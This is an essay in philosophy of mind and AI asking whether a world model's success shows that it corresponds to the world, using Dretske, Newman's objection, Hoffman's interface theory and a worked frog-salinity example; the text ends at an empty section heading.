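# Does a World Model's Success Show That It Corresponds to the World?

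## The question, and what "correspond" can mean

A world model is something inside an animal, a person or a machine that it uses to predict what its surroundings are like or will be like. In a recent example, researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model (a neural network that learns to continue sequences of words) to give directions in Manhattan. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, its directions between any two points were nearly perfect.

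The network may succeed because it contains something that matches the street plan. Or it may contain a huge patchwork of rules for particular corners, which are good enough to get a traveller across town but need not fit together into any street plan. The directions are equally good either way. The researchers concluded that the network had learned the patchwork and not a coherent map of the streets. As a result, its performance collapsed when they blocked 1% of the streets at random, whereas a consistent map would have let it find a way round.

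Arguments about inner models are much older than language models. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism carries a small-scale model of reality in its head, tries out various actions on the model, and picks the best before it moves. His case rested on what such a model would let the organism do. That leaves open whether the model has to match reality to be useful, and if so how closely. The same question arises for a scientific theory that predicts well, and for the eyesight of an animal that has survived.

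### What the words mean

Some definitions of "world model" settle the question in advance. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* collects several from the AI literature, one of which reserves the term for representations that preserve the structure of real things and processes. On that definition, every world model matches the world, and a system with a useful but wrong model doesn't have a world model at all. Other definitions require less. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, requires a model to capture selected properties that matter for its purpose, and the survey *World Models* (2026) requires it to represent whatever is sufficient for useful prediction and control. But even "capture" and "represent" assume some match with the world. It is safer to define a world model by its function, as an internal state or mechanism that a system uses to anticipate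 how its surroundings are or will be. This definition includes bad models, as well as useful ones that match nothing in the world.

Functional success means doing well, by some measure, at the tasks the system uses the model for. The measure might be the share of trips that end at the right address or the number of eggs that hatch. A model can do well by one measure and badly by another.

Viability is a more modest notion. The term comes from the philosopher and psychologist Ernst von Glasersfeld. A model is viable if it has got its user past the obstacles met so far, so viability is pass or fail, unlike functional success, which comes in degrees. Von Glasersfeld's *An Introduction to Radical Constructivism* compares a viable model to a key, which fits if it opens the lock, even though many differently shaped keys can open the same one. He writes that an idea that has served its purpose "proves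 no more and no less than just that".

Correspondence is a match between the model and the world, but the word is incomplete until somebody says what kind of match. Philosophers have the same problem with truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) describes correspondence theories of truth, in the broad sense, as theories on which truth is a relation to some portion of reality, with both the relation and the portion still to be specified. Each time we say that a world model corresponds to the world, we need to specify both.

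### A match without a likeness

Perception can't match the world by looking like it, as a portrait looks like its sitter, though that is the natural way to imagine a match. When someone sees a car, the pattern of neural activity in their head doesn't look like a car. The psychologist Donald Hoffman and his co-authors emphasized this when they argued that perception is an interface for acting on the world and need not resemble anything in it.

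Edelman (2014), in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, accepts that percepts (the internal states that perception produces) resemble nothing outside the head, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the taste of a substance is true. But relations among percepts can still match relations among things. If someone finds two shades of banana yellow more similar to each other than either is to the green of an unripe banana, and the shades really are related that way, the person has got something right about bananas. This doesn't require anything in their head to be yellow. Edelman calls this second-order isomorphism, meaning that similarities among percepts match similarities among things even though the percepts don't resemble the things.

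Edelman holds that the ranking of similarities is preserved only for things that are fairly close together. For hues as far apart as orange and blue, how different they seem depends partly on what the perceiver needs to tell apart. His view that evolution will tend to favour senses that preserve similarity is a conjecture. So he removes one objection to correspondence, that percepts are nothing like their objects, but he doesn't show that any given successful perceiver's percepts correspond to the world.

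### Five kinds of match

Here are the kinds of match worth telling apart, roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest.

- The model carries information about the world: anyone who knew its internal state could make a better guess about the state of the world. Mitchell describes a network for judging skin lesions that responded to rulers in the photograph, because photographs with rulers in them more often showed malignant lesions.
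- It keeps apart states that differ: a man tells his neighbour from her sister, whatever the light and whatever she has done to her hair.
- It preserves order or some other relation: on a map of the solar system, the planet closest to the Sun on paper is the closest in space.
- It predicts what follows: an orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, shows where Earth and Mercury will stand relative to each other tomorrow.
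- It predicts what would follow from an intervention, which is a deliberate change to some variable: a gravitational simulator can give the Earth's orbit for a Sun with 5% more mass.

The solar-system examples come from a scale of models by the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, which Mitchell recounts. Andreas places a look-up table, which stores answers to a fixed set of questions, below the map.

The ruler example shows how weak the first kind of correspondence is. The network's response did carry information about malignancy in those photographs, but it had nothing to do with what a lesion is. It would stop carrying that information if doctors stopped photographing suspicious lesions next to rulers.

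An encoding *f* maps states of the world to the internal states that stand for them. It preserves a relation R among states of the world, such as "hotter than", as a relation S among internal states, such as "higher up the tube", if S holds between *f*(*w*) and *f*(*v*) whenever R holds between two states *w* and *v*. The encoding is then called a structure-preserving map, or homomorphism, for that pair of relations. A mercury thermometer meets this definition within its range. How much this shows depends entirely on the choice of R and S, and for some choices it shows nothing. If R is "at least as hot as" and S is "at least as high as", a broken thermometer with its mercury stuck at one mark also meets the definition, since every reading is at least as high as every other. Claiming that an encoding preserves order is therefore informative only if one also specifies which differences in the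 world the encoding distinguishes.

A match can also come free in a less obvious way, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out. Their example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is the actual living room, and the model is the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. For the network to contain this model there must be a rule for reading the position off the network's internal activity and a rule for reading it off the room, and the two readings must agree. Now allow any rules whatever. A researcher can read the activity in any way at all, and then define the "feature of the room" as whatever in the room happens to produce that reading. The two agree by construction, and every network has a world model. Li and colleagues block this by requiring both rules to come from a class of simple functions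 fixed beforehand. They also refuse to infer a model from good performance. A program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. (Defined by its job, the table would be a world model of a very poor kind. The disagreement is over the label, and nobody thinks the table contains anything like the rules of the game.)

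For a model that predicts, correspondence also involves change over time. Suppose the world goes from state *w* to state T(*w*) in one step, and the model updates its own state by a rule U. The model matches the world's dynamics if U(*f*(*w*)) = *f*(T(*w*)) for every state *w*. In other words, encoding the present state and running the model forward one step gives the same result as waiting one step and encoding the new state. For interventions, the equation U*ₐ*(*f*(*w*)) = *f*(T*ₐ*(*w*)) has to hold separately for each action *a*, including actions nobody has yet taken. Zhu makes much the same distinction between models that learn regularities by watching and models that predict how the environment responds to what the agent does.

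A model can correctly predict which events follow which and still be wrong about the effects of intervening. Someone who has only ever watched barometers may predict storms very well from a falling needle, yet wrongly expect to bring one on by pushing the needle down. Edelman's account blurs this distinction a little. He counts it as a perceptual truth when someone takes thunder to be caused by lightning, but his formal definition follows Hume and treats cause and effect as two events in close succession. A creature that merely expects thunder after lightning would satisfy that definition. He adds that animals and children make their causal knowledge more reliable by acting on things, and acting would distinguish knowing a cause from merely expecting one event after another.

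### Six pools and a frog

The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical example adapted from *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022). A frog lays its eggs in brackish water, and the eggs fail if the water is too salty or not salty enough.

Suppose there are six pools, with salinities 1 through 6, and the frog is equally likely to be at any of them. The frog has only three percepts, red, green and blue, so it can't have a different one for each pool. Here are two ways it might be built.

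| Salinity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-preserving encoding | red | red | green | green | blue | blue |
| Payoff-tuned encoding | red | blue | green | green | blue | red |

The order-preserving encoding groups the pools as {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, so each percept covers neighbouring values of a real quantity. The payoff-tuned encoding groups them as {1,6}, {2,5}, {3,4}, putting together pools that are about equally good for a frog to lay eggs in. The freshest and saltiest pools therefore look identical to the frog.

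Berke and colleagues, like others who run simulations of this kind, call encodings of the first type "veridical." Their simulations have eleven levels of a resource and two percepts, red and green. An encoding counts as veridical if the levels the animal sees as red are all higher or all lower than the levels it sees as green. An animal that can only tell the lowest two levels from the other nine would pass this test. "Order-preserving" is a more accurate term, because the test checks only whether the percepts preserve the order of the levels.

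We can't tell which frog's percepts correspond to the world by comparing information or the number of distinctions, because the frogs are equal on both. Each frog starts with six possible pools and is left with two after looking at the water, so it gains log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of information. The six pools form fifteen pairs, and each frog's encoding merges three of these pairs and distinguishes the other twelve.

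Only the first frog's percepts preserve the order of salinity. For that frog, red, green and blue mean increasingly salty water, with average salinities of 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5. For the second frog, the average is 3.5 whichever percept it has. Its percepts carry as much information about salinity as the first frog's, but they are useless as a gauge of how salty the water is. They do preserve the order of another real property of the water, the distance of its salinity from the middle of the range.

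Either frog could be the better predictor, depending on how the pools change. Suppose a dry month raises every pool by two steps, up to a ceiling of 6. The first frog can learn an exact rule: red turns to green, green turns to blue, and blue stays blue. The second frog can't, because a green pool might become blue (3 goes to 5) or red (4 goes to 6), and its other two percepts are just as ambiguous. Suppose instead that a flood mixes the water, so that each pool moves one step towards the middle and pools 3 and 4 stay as they are. Then the second frog can learn an exact rule, with red turning to blue, blue turning to green, and green staying green. The first frog can't, because a red pool might stay red (1 goes to 2) or turn green (2 goes to 3).

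This is why the five kinds of match form only a rough scale. An encoding can fail to preserve the order of salinity and still support perfect predictions about some changes in salinity. It is also why saying that a model "partly corresponds" to the world is uninformative. Both frogs' percepts partly correspond, since each matches the world in some respects but not all. The claim becomes worth debating once it specifies the kind of match and the property, such as that the percepts preserve the order of salinity, or that they can be used to predict what a flood will do.

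The same thing happens with real systems. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tests formal world models that language models wrote for games and other situations, using several checks that each measure a different kind of match. Of 135 game models, 134 passed a mechanical audit of whether the model was valid, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. The audit alone would have made the game models look nearly flawless. Across all 410 first attempts, including those for other situations, the average score for structural agreement was 0.366, where 1 is a perfect match. The structural score has limits too, because the comparison stops at a depth of three and marks a model down for using a coarser or finer level of detail that may be legitimate.

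### Who disagrees, and over what

Realists think that a good enough model succeeds because it corresponds to how things are. In AI, the best-known version of this view is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes that capable neural networks come to represent the world in the same way because they are all approximating the same reality. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) accept that this would be a simple explanation of the similarities, but they side with the pragmatists, who judge a model by its use and expect networks to agree only where they face similar demands. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects that we would see the same convergence if large models had only developed similar useful structures. Realism also has doubters outside AI. Radical constructivists such as von Glasersfeld think success shows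 that a model is viable but nothing about a world beyond experience. Defenders of Hoffman's interface theory think evolution tunes perception to payoffs at the expense of truth. Constructive empiricists require a scientific theory to be right only about what people can observe.

Some of this disagreement shrinks once we specify the kind of match. Bosch and colleagues illustrate the pragmatist view with a hunting tiger, which needs to know where the prey is and what it can do about it, but doesn't need a simulation down to the particles. That is right, but the tiger's model of where the prey is still has to agree with where the prey is. This is a narrow kind of correspondence, and a realist could accept the example without conceding anything. The remaining questions are whether success is evidence for that kind of match, and how much more it could support.

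Assessing a particular case starts with settling what kind of match someone is claiming, and in what respect. The next step is to ask what the representations causally depend on, because an internal state that would have been the same whatever the world was like can't succeed by tracking the world. The third is to examine the success itself, including what was rewarded, how many different tasks it covered, and whether the system could have done those tasks without a model of the kind claimed. The fourth is to weigh rival explanations, such as luck and selection. Direct tests come last. They first check what the system does in new situations and then, where possible, examine its internal representations. These tests are the most informative step and usually take the most resources, and nobody can design one without having decided what the model is supposed to match.

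## Tracing what the representations causally depend on

The simplest argument from success to correspondence goes by way of causes:

1. A model guides action well only if its states vary with the conditions that matter to the action.
2. They vary in this way because those conditions cause them.
3. A state that causally depends on a condition corresponds to it, at least in part.
4. So a model that guides action well must correspond to the world, at least in part.

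The argument requires no assumptions about evolution or training, so it would apply equally to a frog, a robot and a scientific theory. How much it establishes depends on what "in part" means.

### Why success needs causes

Suppose a frog gains 3 points by laying eggs in pool 3 or 4, loses 3 by laying in any other pool, and scores 0 if it moves on. A frog that lays everywhere averages −1 per pool, and one that never lays averages 0. If a frog's percepts are statistically independent of salinity, the pools it sees as green are the same mixture as the pools it sees as red, so it still loses an average of 1 point each time it lays in a green one. No rule based on such percepts can beat never laying. The order-preserving frog and the payoff-tuned frog can both beat it, because they see only pools 3 and 4 as green. Laying only in green pools earns them an average of 1 point per pool.

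The same reasoning holds for any payoffs. If a system does better on average than it could by always taking the best single action, its states must depend statistically on conditions that affect the payoff. The comparison with a fixed action is essential because a frog that lays its eggs in every pool does perfectly without percepts if every pool is suitable. The result is also about averages, so it doesn't apply to a single success, such as getting the right time from a stopped clock.

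Showing that representations causally depend on something takes more than showing that they vary with it. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), the philosopher Fred Dretske treats information as an objective relation that exists whether or not anybody can read it. A signal carries the information that P if the probability of P is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. A lawful connection must underlie the probability. Dretske's thermometer carries the information that his room is at 72°F, because it wouldn't read 72 unless the room were at that temperature. It carries no information about your room, even if your room is also at 72°F. Similarly, someone who correctly describes your future from tea leaves conveys no information unless the arrangement of the leaves somehow depends on what you are going to do.

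A model's state can depend on a condition that doesn't cause it. Tomorrow's storm can't cause today's barometer reading, but, as Dretske notes, the barometer depends on conditions in the atmosphere and so, indirectly, on the coming weather. World models exist to anticipate conditions, and future conditions can't cause a model's present states. "Those conditions cause them" is therefore too strong. The argument should require only that the model's states and the conditions they anticipate have causes in common.

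Philosophers had already tied perception to causes. In what Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, calls the standard version of this view, an account of what it is to perceive an object must mention the object's role in causing the perceiver's impression. If someone's impression exactly fits the clock in front of them but the clock had no part in causing it, McGinn, in *Causality and Perception*, would call it a veridical hallucination, which is accurate by luck and isn't seeing. *Folk intuitions about the causal theory of perception* disputes whether the causal condition is part of the concept of seeing, but the argument from success needs only the weaker claim that percepts do in fact have such causes.

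Causal dependence can also produce a match without any success. In *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, Adams and Maher describe a fossilized Megalosaurus thigh bone dug up in 1676. The fossil's size and shape depend on those of the original bone from 166 million years ago, so it carries information about that bone. The fossil matches the bone because of how it formed, and it doesn't use this information for anything.

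The same thinking applies to beliefs. In *The Missing Math of Map-Making*, Wentworth borrows the example of a clever arguer hired by the owner of a box to persuade people that it contains a diamond. The arguer writes down the conclusion first, then lists every sign in its favour and leaves out the rest. The conclusion depends on who paid, not on where the diamond is, so further argument can't make it any truer. Wentworth wants a mathematical theory of processes that produce accurate maps, and admits that a large piece is missing. A street map of New York drawn from photographs leaves out nearly everything in them, yet we still call it accurate, and it isn't obvious how to explain why in terms of information.

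### What the frogs' percepts carry

A frog that could tell exactly which of the six pools it was at would have log₂ 6, or about 2.585, bits of information about salinity. Each frog's percepts carry log₂ 3, or about 1.585, of those bits. Any way of sorting the six pools into three pairs gives the same figure, because it depends only on the sizes of the groups. Of the fifteen ways to do this, only {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} pairs every pool with a neighbour. So we could learn that a frog's three percepts depend on salinity, and even that they carry log₂ 3 bits about it, and still have no reason to think they preserve its order.

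Examining the causal dependence more closely can even mislead. Suppose we add salt to pool 1 in five steps until it is as salty as pool 6. The order-preserving frog's percept changes at two of the steps. The payoff-tuned frog's percept changes at four, going red, blue, green, green, blue, red. An experimenter who measured causal dependence by how often added salt changes the percept would wrongly conclude that the payoff-tuned frog is the better judge of salt.

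Relabelling the percepts doesn't change the information either. If we swap two colours in the order-preserving frog, so that it sees the freshest pools as green and the middle ones as red, each percept still narrows the possibilities to the same two pools, and anyone who knows about the swap can undo it. In symbols, I(W; g(X)) = I(W; X), where I is the information that one variable carries about another, W is the state of the world, X is the percept and g is any one-to-one relabelling. But if some later process in the frog treats red, green and blue as low, medium and high, it will get the order of the pools wrong after the swap, even though the number of bits is unchanged.

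Further processing can't recover distinctions that the encoding has lost. If the frog derives a further state Y from its percept X alone, then I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X), by the data-processing inequality. Suppose the frog reduces its three percepts to "lay" for green and "move on" for the others. Its information about W falls from 1.585 bits to 0.918. No later calculation from "move on" alone can recover whether the pool looked red or blue, just as none could recover from the green percept whether the pool was 3 or 4.

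Dretske's companion principle for perfect copies, the xerox principle, says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. This is one of his reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, two links could each qualify at 0.91 while the whole chain fell short at about 0.83. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thinks this requirement is a mistake, and it is certainly hard for real sense organs to meet because they are noisy. Measuring information in bits avoids the dispute because it allows for noise.

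However, Dretske's definition includes what the information is about, which counting bits leaves out. Red carries the information that the salinity is below 3 for the order-preserving frog, and that it is either 1 or 6 for the payoff-tuned frog. So the causal argument does show that each percept depends on something true about the world, though not necessarily on a property anyone would have thought to ask about.

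How much an animal can learn from a percept also depends on what it already knows. In Dretske's chess example, you can work out where your opponent's knight is by learning that it isn't on one square, provided you know that the other squares it could have reached are occupied. Suppose both frogs already know that the pool is one of the three freshest. The payoff-tuned frog can now identify the pool exactly from its percept, while the order-preserving frog still can't tell pool 1 from pool 2. So which encoding is more informative about salinity can depend on the animal's prior knowledge.

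### Mistakes, and causes near and far

A percept that can match the world should also be able to mismatch it. Adams and Maher, following the philosopher Tyler Burge, explain why causal dependence doesn't allow for mismatch. The fossil indicates whatever gave it its shape, so it can't misrepresent the bone. People can misread it, for instance by taking some of the surrounding rock for part of the fossil, but then the mistake is theirs. Suppose a kind of algae makes pool 5 look red to the order-preserving frog. On a purely causal account, red just indicates "fresh water or algae," so the frog hasn't mistaken a salty pool for a fresh one, though we want to say it has. Dretske accepts that false information isn't a kind of information.

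His solution is that a structure in the brain acquires, through learning, the function of carrying a certain piece of information. A false belief is a later instance of that structure that fails to carry it. Other philosophers say the function comes from evolution, so that a percept is supposed to indicate whatever it indicated when it helped the animal's ancestors to breed.

This allows percepts to be mistaken, but it weakens the argument from success. If usefulness helps determine what a percept is about, that usefulness isn't independent evidence that the percept is accurate. The history may not even determine what the percept is about. In the ancestral pools, "salinity 3 or 4" and "good for eggs" picked out the same water, so green's function could have been to indicate either. Burge adds that a sense can fulfill its function without being accurate, since quick, inaccurate senses often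 serve an animal better than slow, accurate ones.

Causal chains also have many links. The frog's percept depends on the salt at its skin, on the water around it, on the pool as a whole and on last month's rain. McGinn raises the same problem when he asks whether the cause of seeing a clock is the clock or only its surface. Grice requires the object to be causally involved in the right kind of way but, in a passage that *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing* quotes, leaves it to "the specialist" to find out what that way is.

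Vision scientists have part of an answer. A square table casts differently shaped images on the retina as someone walks around it, and a table of some other shape could have cast any one of those images, yet the person still sees one square table. Burge attributes this to constancy mechanisms, automatic processes that turn many different sensory inputs into one response that tracks a single thing at a distance. They do this by disregarding unlikely causes, such as a table that changes shape as someone walks past. Burge thinks that having such a mechanism is enough for a sensory state to count as accurate or inaccurate. Adams and Maher disagree. They argue that constancy mechanisms are too similar to mere sensory responses for only one of the two to represent the world.

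Whoever is right about that, constancy suggests a useful experiment: researchers can change what reaches the senses while keeping the distant object the same, then change the object while keeping the input as similar as possible. The network that responded to rulers in photographs of skin lesions would probably fail this test, because adding a ruler next to a harmless mole may change the network's classification even though the skin is the same. Researchers can run similar tests on a network's internal activity.

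### Newman's objection

The causal argument so far shows that the representations carry information, but not that they have any particular structure. In 1927 Bertrand Russell claimed almost the reverse, that structure is all we can know about the world outside our percepts. Votsis explains in *The Upward Path to Structural Realism* that Russell took percepts to lie at the end of causal chains and different percepts to imply different stimuli. When we hear notes of different pitch, we can infer that their causes can be ordered by some property that corresponds to pitch, but we can't know what that property is.

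In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman showed that this leaves almost nothing to know. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that a relation R holds between members of one system exactly when a relation S holds between their partners in the other. Newman's example is a diagram with a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two who know each other. The diagram has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people.

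If we say only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we say nothing about its objects except how many there are. Any such structure can be drawn as a pattern of lines among *n* dots. We can pair any *n* objects with the dots, one to each, in any order, and say that two objects stand in relation R if a line joins their dots. The objects then have the structure of the pattern.

The same trick works for any frog's encoding, which will always preserve some order among the pools if we choose the order to fit it. Suppose a third frog's encoding was chosen at random, and it sees pools 1 and 4 as red, 2 and 6 as green, and 3 and 5 as blue. Its percepts preserve the order that puts 1 and 4 first, then 2 and 6, then 3 and 5.

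Newman considered the reply that R must be a real relation and not just a list of pairs. He answered that real relations are easy to find. Once the objects have names, "denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a real relation among them, and similar ways of naming objects can generate any structure. We could require R to be an important relation, but we can't rank the candidates by importance if we know only which objects they connect. Newman concluded that Russell would have to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation. He suggested "causal proximity," which holds between events that overlap or are next to each other in space and time.

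Logicians now apply the result to whole theories. A theory's Ramsey sentence replaces each theoretical term, such as "electron," with "there is something that…", which keeps only the structure of the theory's claims about unobservable things. According to *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), this sentence is true if and only if the theory can get the observable facts right with the correct number of unobservable objects. The paper concludes that structural realism is really a form of anti-realism.

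Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that Newman's objection fails to show that claims about structure are uninformative. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that there are some relations that satisfy the theory, which tells us only how many objects there are. On the second, we know the structure of the relations that actually hold between the objects, which tells us much more. The second reading raises the question of what singles out those relations.

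A causal link could fix which relation the percepts must preserve. Let R hold between two pools if adding salt to the first would make its water like the water in the second. This relation doesn't depend on how anyone pairs things off. As salt is added, the order-preserving frog's percept goes from red to green to blue and never returns to an earlier color. The payoff-tuned frog's percept goes red, blue, green, red, and the third frog's goes red, green, blue, red, blue, green. With R defined by the effect of salt, "its percepts preserve order" is true of the first frog and false of the other two, so whether the claim is true depends on the frog.

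Newman saw a problem with this answer. Russell wanted to say that we know only structure, but someone who knows what causation is knows more than structure, and it is then unclear why we couldn't know other qualities of things as well. Eilan (2013), in *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception*, argues that a generalized version of the objection threatens every causal theory of perception. One way to see the threat is to treat "causes" as just another term in our theory, since "there is some relation, call it causing" is as easy to satisfy as the rest of the Ramsey sentence.

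A realist can reply that the frog's percepts depend on the salt because the salt acts on the frog, whatever anyone's theory says about it. This is a good reply when a biologist, who is outside the frog's model, can add salt to the pool and observe the effect. It is harder to make when the model is the whole of human knowledge, because nobody is outside that model to do the same.

### Keys and sieves

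Von Glasersfeld rejects the causal step. He compares a viable model to a key that fits a lock. Fitting is a capacity of the key, and we can't learn from it what the lock is like. He thinks evolution works in the same way. The environment only eliminates variants that can't live in it, so it may cause extinction but never causes an organism's ability to survive. Experience likewise eliminates ideas that fail. We encounter the real world only where our constructions break down, and even then we have to describe the breakdown in the concepts we used to build them.

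Whether a key tells us anything about a lock depends on the lock. Old warded locks have fixed obstructions inside, and a skeleton key opens them because someone has filed away every part that would catch. In an ordinary pin-tumbler lock, each pin has to rise to a particular height, so the keys that open it can have different handles but must have cuts that match those heights. A frog that lives among uniformly good pools has something like a skeleton key, because it can succeed without telling good pools from bad. But if it repeatedly picks good pools out of a mixture, it has to be right about which pools are good, even if it is wrong about everything else.

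Von Glasersfeld's claim about elimination is harder to defend. A gravel sieve only holds stones back, but a wider mesh would have let larger ones through. The sizes of the stones in the heap underneath therefore depend on the mesh and carry information about it. In the same way, if the pools had been fresher over the generations, different frogs would be alive today. This is causal dependence in the same sense as the thermometer's. It is limited, since no one could work out from the heap what the sieve was made of.

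### Nobody can check from outside

Von Glasersfeld also repeats the ancient sceptical argument that we can check perceptions only against other perceptions. An apple seems smooth, sweet and yellow, but to find out whether it really is, we can only look, touch and taste again. We can't compare what we perceive with the apple as it was before anyone perceived it.

*The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, an essay by Worley on the web forum LessWrong, makes a related argument about truth. Worley argues that we can't judge how well a map corresponds to its territory, because we have only experience to check it against. Worley prefers to call a belief true to the extent that it predicts experience, because this requires one fewer assumption.

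A critic in the comments imagines that the universe is a huge Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules, and that some of the patterns in it are conscious observers. One observer believes that there is a complete list of which cells are on at each moment. The observer could never write the list down, because the list is far bigger than the observer. But the belief is true, and if every prediction the observer bases on it comes true, the observer has good reason to be confident in it. Worley agrees that someone could treat this belief as a hypothesis and become increasingly confident in it, and objects only to assuming it at the outset. Another commenter says that our maps set a lower bound on the causal complexity of whatever generates our experience. Worley similarly replies that we may infer this but don't need to assume it.

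A realist can accept those terms. The claim that conditions in the world cause our percepts to vary is a hypothesis, but a very well supported one. The lack of a direct check is a more serious problem for claims about the world's structure, because two hypotheses about the world might predict exactly the same experiences, and then we couldn't tell from experience which is right.

The problem is much less serious for frogs and robots. A biologist can measure a pool's salinity and compare the reading with what the frog does. The reading is another perception, but it does not depend on the frog's percepts.

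### Causes as part of the model

Perhaps causation itself is part of the model. Von Glasersfeld finds this idea in the early eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico, who held that we can know only what we have made. In his reading of Vico, causes come from how we put our experience together. If so, "the salt caused the percept" describes how we have organized our experience, and we can't use it to connect that experience with something outside it.

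Hoffman reaches a similar view from his claim that evolution shaped our senses for fitness, not truth. The Psychonomic Society's *The Interface Theory of Perception* explains it with a computer desktop. When we move a file's icon to the trash, electric currents hidden by the desktop delete the file, not the movement of the icon. Likewise, when a tennis racquet seems to send a ball across the court, both are icons and the real causes are hidden. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash extend this to the brain in *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, claiming that neurons are also icons and cause none of our behaviour or experiences.

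The three of them present this as a testable theory. It predicts that physical objects have no definite position, momentum or spin when nobody is observing them. They cite an experiment on entangled electrons as consistent with this prediction. But physicists still disagree about how to interpret such experiments, and under some interpretations objects have definite positions even when unobserved. Results about the spin of electrons are also weak evidence about the saltiness of a pool.

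If Hoffman is right, the biologist who adds salt and watches the frog has only traced one icon to another. But on Hoffman's theory, percepts must still depend on something. When a critic accused the theory of degenerating into solipsism (the view that only one's own mind exists or can be known), he and his co-authors replied that it includes a world W distinct from the percepts X. They describe perception as a mapping from W to X. So they accept that percepts depend on the world, but deny that salt, pools and space are the right terms for describing it. They also say that we can infer nothing about the objective world from successful prediction except a lower bound on its cardinality (the number of elements it contains). That is close to what Newman said Russell was left with, and for a similar reason, since the theory doesn't specify which relations in W the percepts preserve.

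The desktop example shows more correspondence than that, even though nothing on the screen looks like a file or has the power to delete one. Separate files have separate icons. The desktop also preserves a relation between files, since a document that appears inside a folder on the screen is inside that folder in the file system. The user can predict the effects of actions too, because dragging an icon to the trash usually removes that file and leaves the others alone.

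Hoffman could answer that we know this only because engineers built the desktop and can look behind it, whereas nobody can look behind perception. That would be a good reason to suspend judgment about the structure of W, but not to conclude that our terms for describing W are wrong. He needs his evolutionary argument to support that conclusion, and it has to show that the world differs from our percepts, not merely that it might.

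### Whether obstacles concede the point

Constructivists also seem to need something outside experience. Von Glasersfeld says experience constantly confirms that the world is full of obstacles we didn't deliberately put in our way. The philosopher Edmond Wright, arguing from the constructivist side, writes of an "external source of experience" that produces constraints, and so causes them.

If the obstacles aren't our own work, then whether a model fails or survives depends on something besides the model. Its survival so far rules out every way the world could have been that would have made it fail by now. By Dretske's definition, the model's success therefore carries information about the world. To that extent, the constructivist has conceded causal dependence.

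Von Glasersfeld could reply that some obstacles come from our own earlier constructions. A bricklayer who uses only bricks will find that every door and window needs an arch above it. He would be wrong to call this a law of an absolute world, since the need comes from his choice of bricks. But that choice doesn't explain why unsupported bricks fall when he leaves an arch out.

He could also reply that "obstacle" and "outside" are themselves terms in a model. He says radical constructivism is a possible model of how we come to know things, not a picture of reality. This saves him from contradicting himself, but it also means he can't deny that there is a causal link between the world and survival, because that would be a claim about reality too. He can only decline to say whether there is one.

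His best reply is to accept that success carries information, but only a little. In *Why Constructivism Must be Radical* he explains viability as usefulness in accomplishing a task, and a task exposes only the errors that interfere with it. If the frog's task is to lay its eggs where they will hatch, its success rules out worlds in which the pools it sees as green kill the eggs. But the order-preserving frog and the payoff-tuned frog both succeed at this task. Success therefore gives no reason to think that red, green and blue stand for increasing amounts of salt, because a frog that had the order wrong would have done just as well.

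## Asking what the success was success at

So far the frogs' task has had only two outcomes, a good pool or a bad one, and both frogs do it perfectly. They perform differently when there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose eggs laid in pools 1 to 6 produce 0, 1, 3, 3, 1 and 0 surviving tadpoles.

### What each frog thinks a pool is worth

Each frog can learn from experience what payoff to expect from each colour. Its best estimate for any pool is the average payoff of all the pools that look the same to it.

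| Pool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual payoff | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Order-preserving frog's estimate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Payoff-tuned frog's estimate | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

We can measure the error in a frog's estimates by their mean squared error. For each pool *w*, we square the difference between the actual payoff *v*(*w*) and the frog's estimate *e*(*w*), then average over the six pools: (1/6) Σ (*v*(*w*) − *e*(*w*))². The order-preserving frog is off by 0.5 in four pools, so its error is 4 × 0.25 / 6, or about 0.167. The payoff-tuned frog's error is 0.

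If the frogs have to judge salinity instead, the ranking reverses. The order-preserving frog's error is 0.25, and the payoff-tuned frog's is about 2.92, the same as for a frog that senses nothing and always guesses 3.5.

Better estimates of payoff lead to more tadpoles. Suppose a frog has to choose between two different pools picked at random. The payoff-tuned frog always gets the better payoff and averages 2.13 tadpoles. The order-preserving frog averages 2.00, because red and blue seem equally good to it, so it sometimes lays in pool 1 when it could have had pool 5. The difference is less than 7%, but a small, steady advantage is enough for selection to act on over many generations. If this were the only task that mattered, evolution would favour the payoff-tuned frog, even though it can't tell the freshest water from the saltiest.

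Hoffman's interface theory generalizes from cases like this to our own senses.

### Games between ways of seeing

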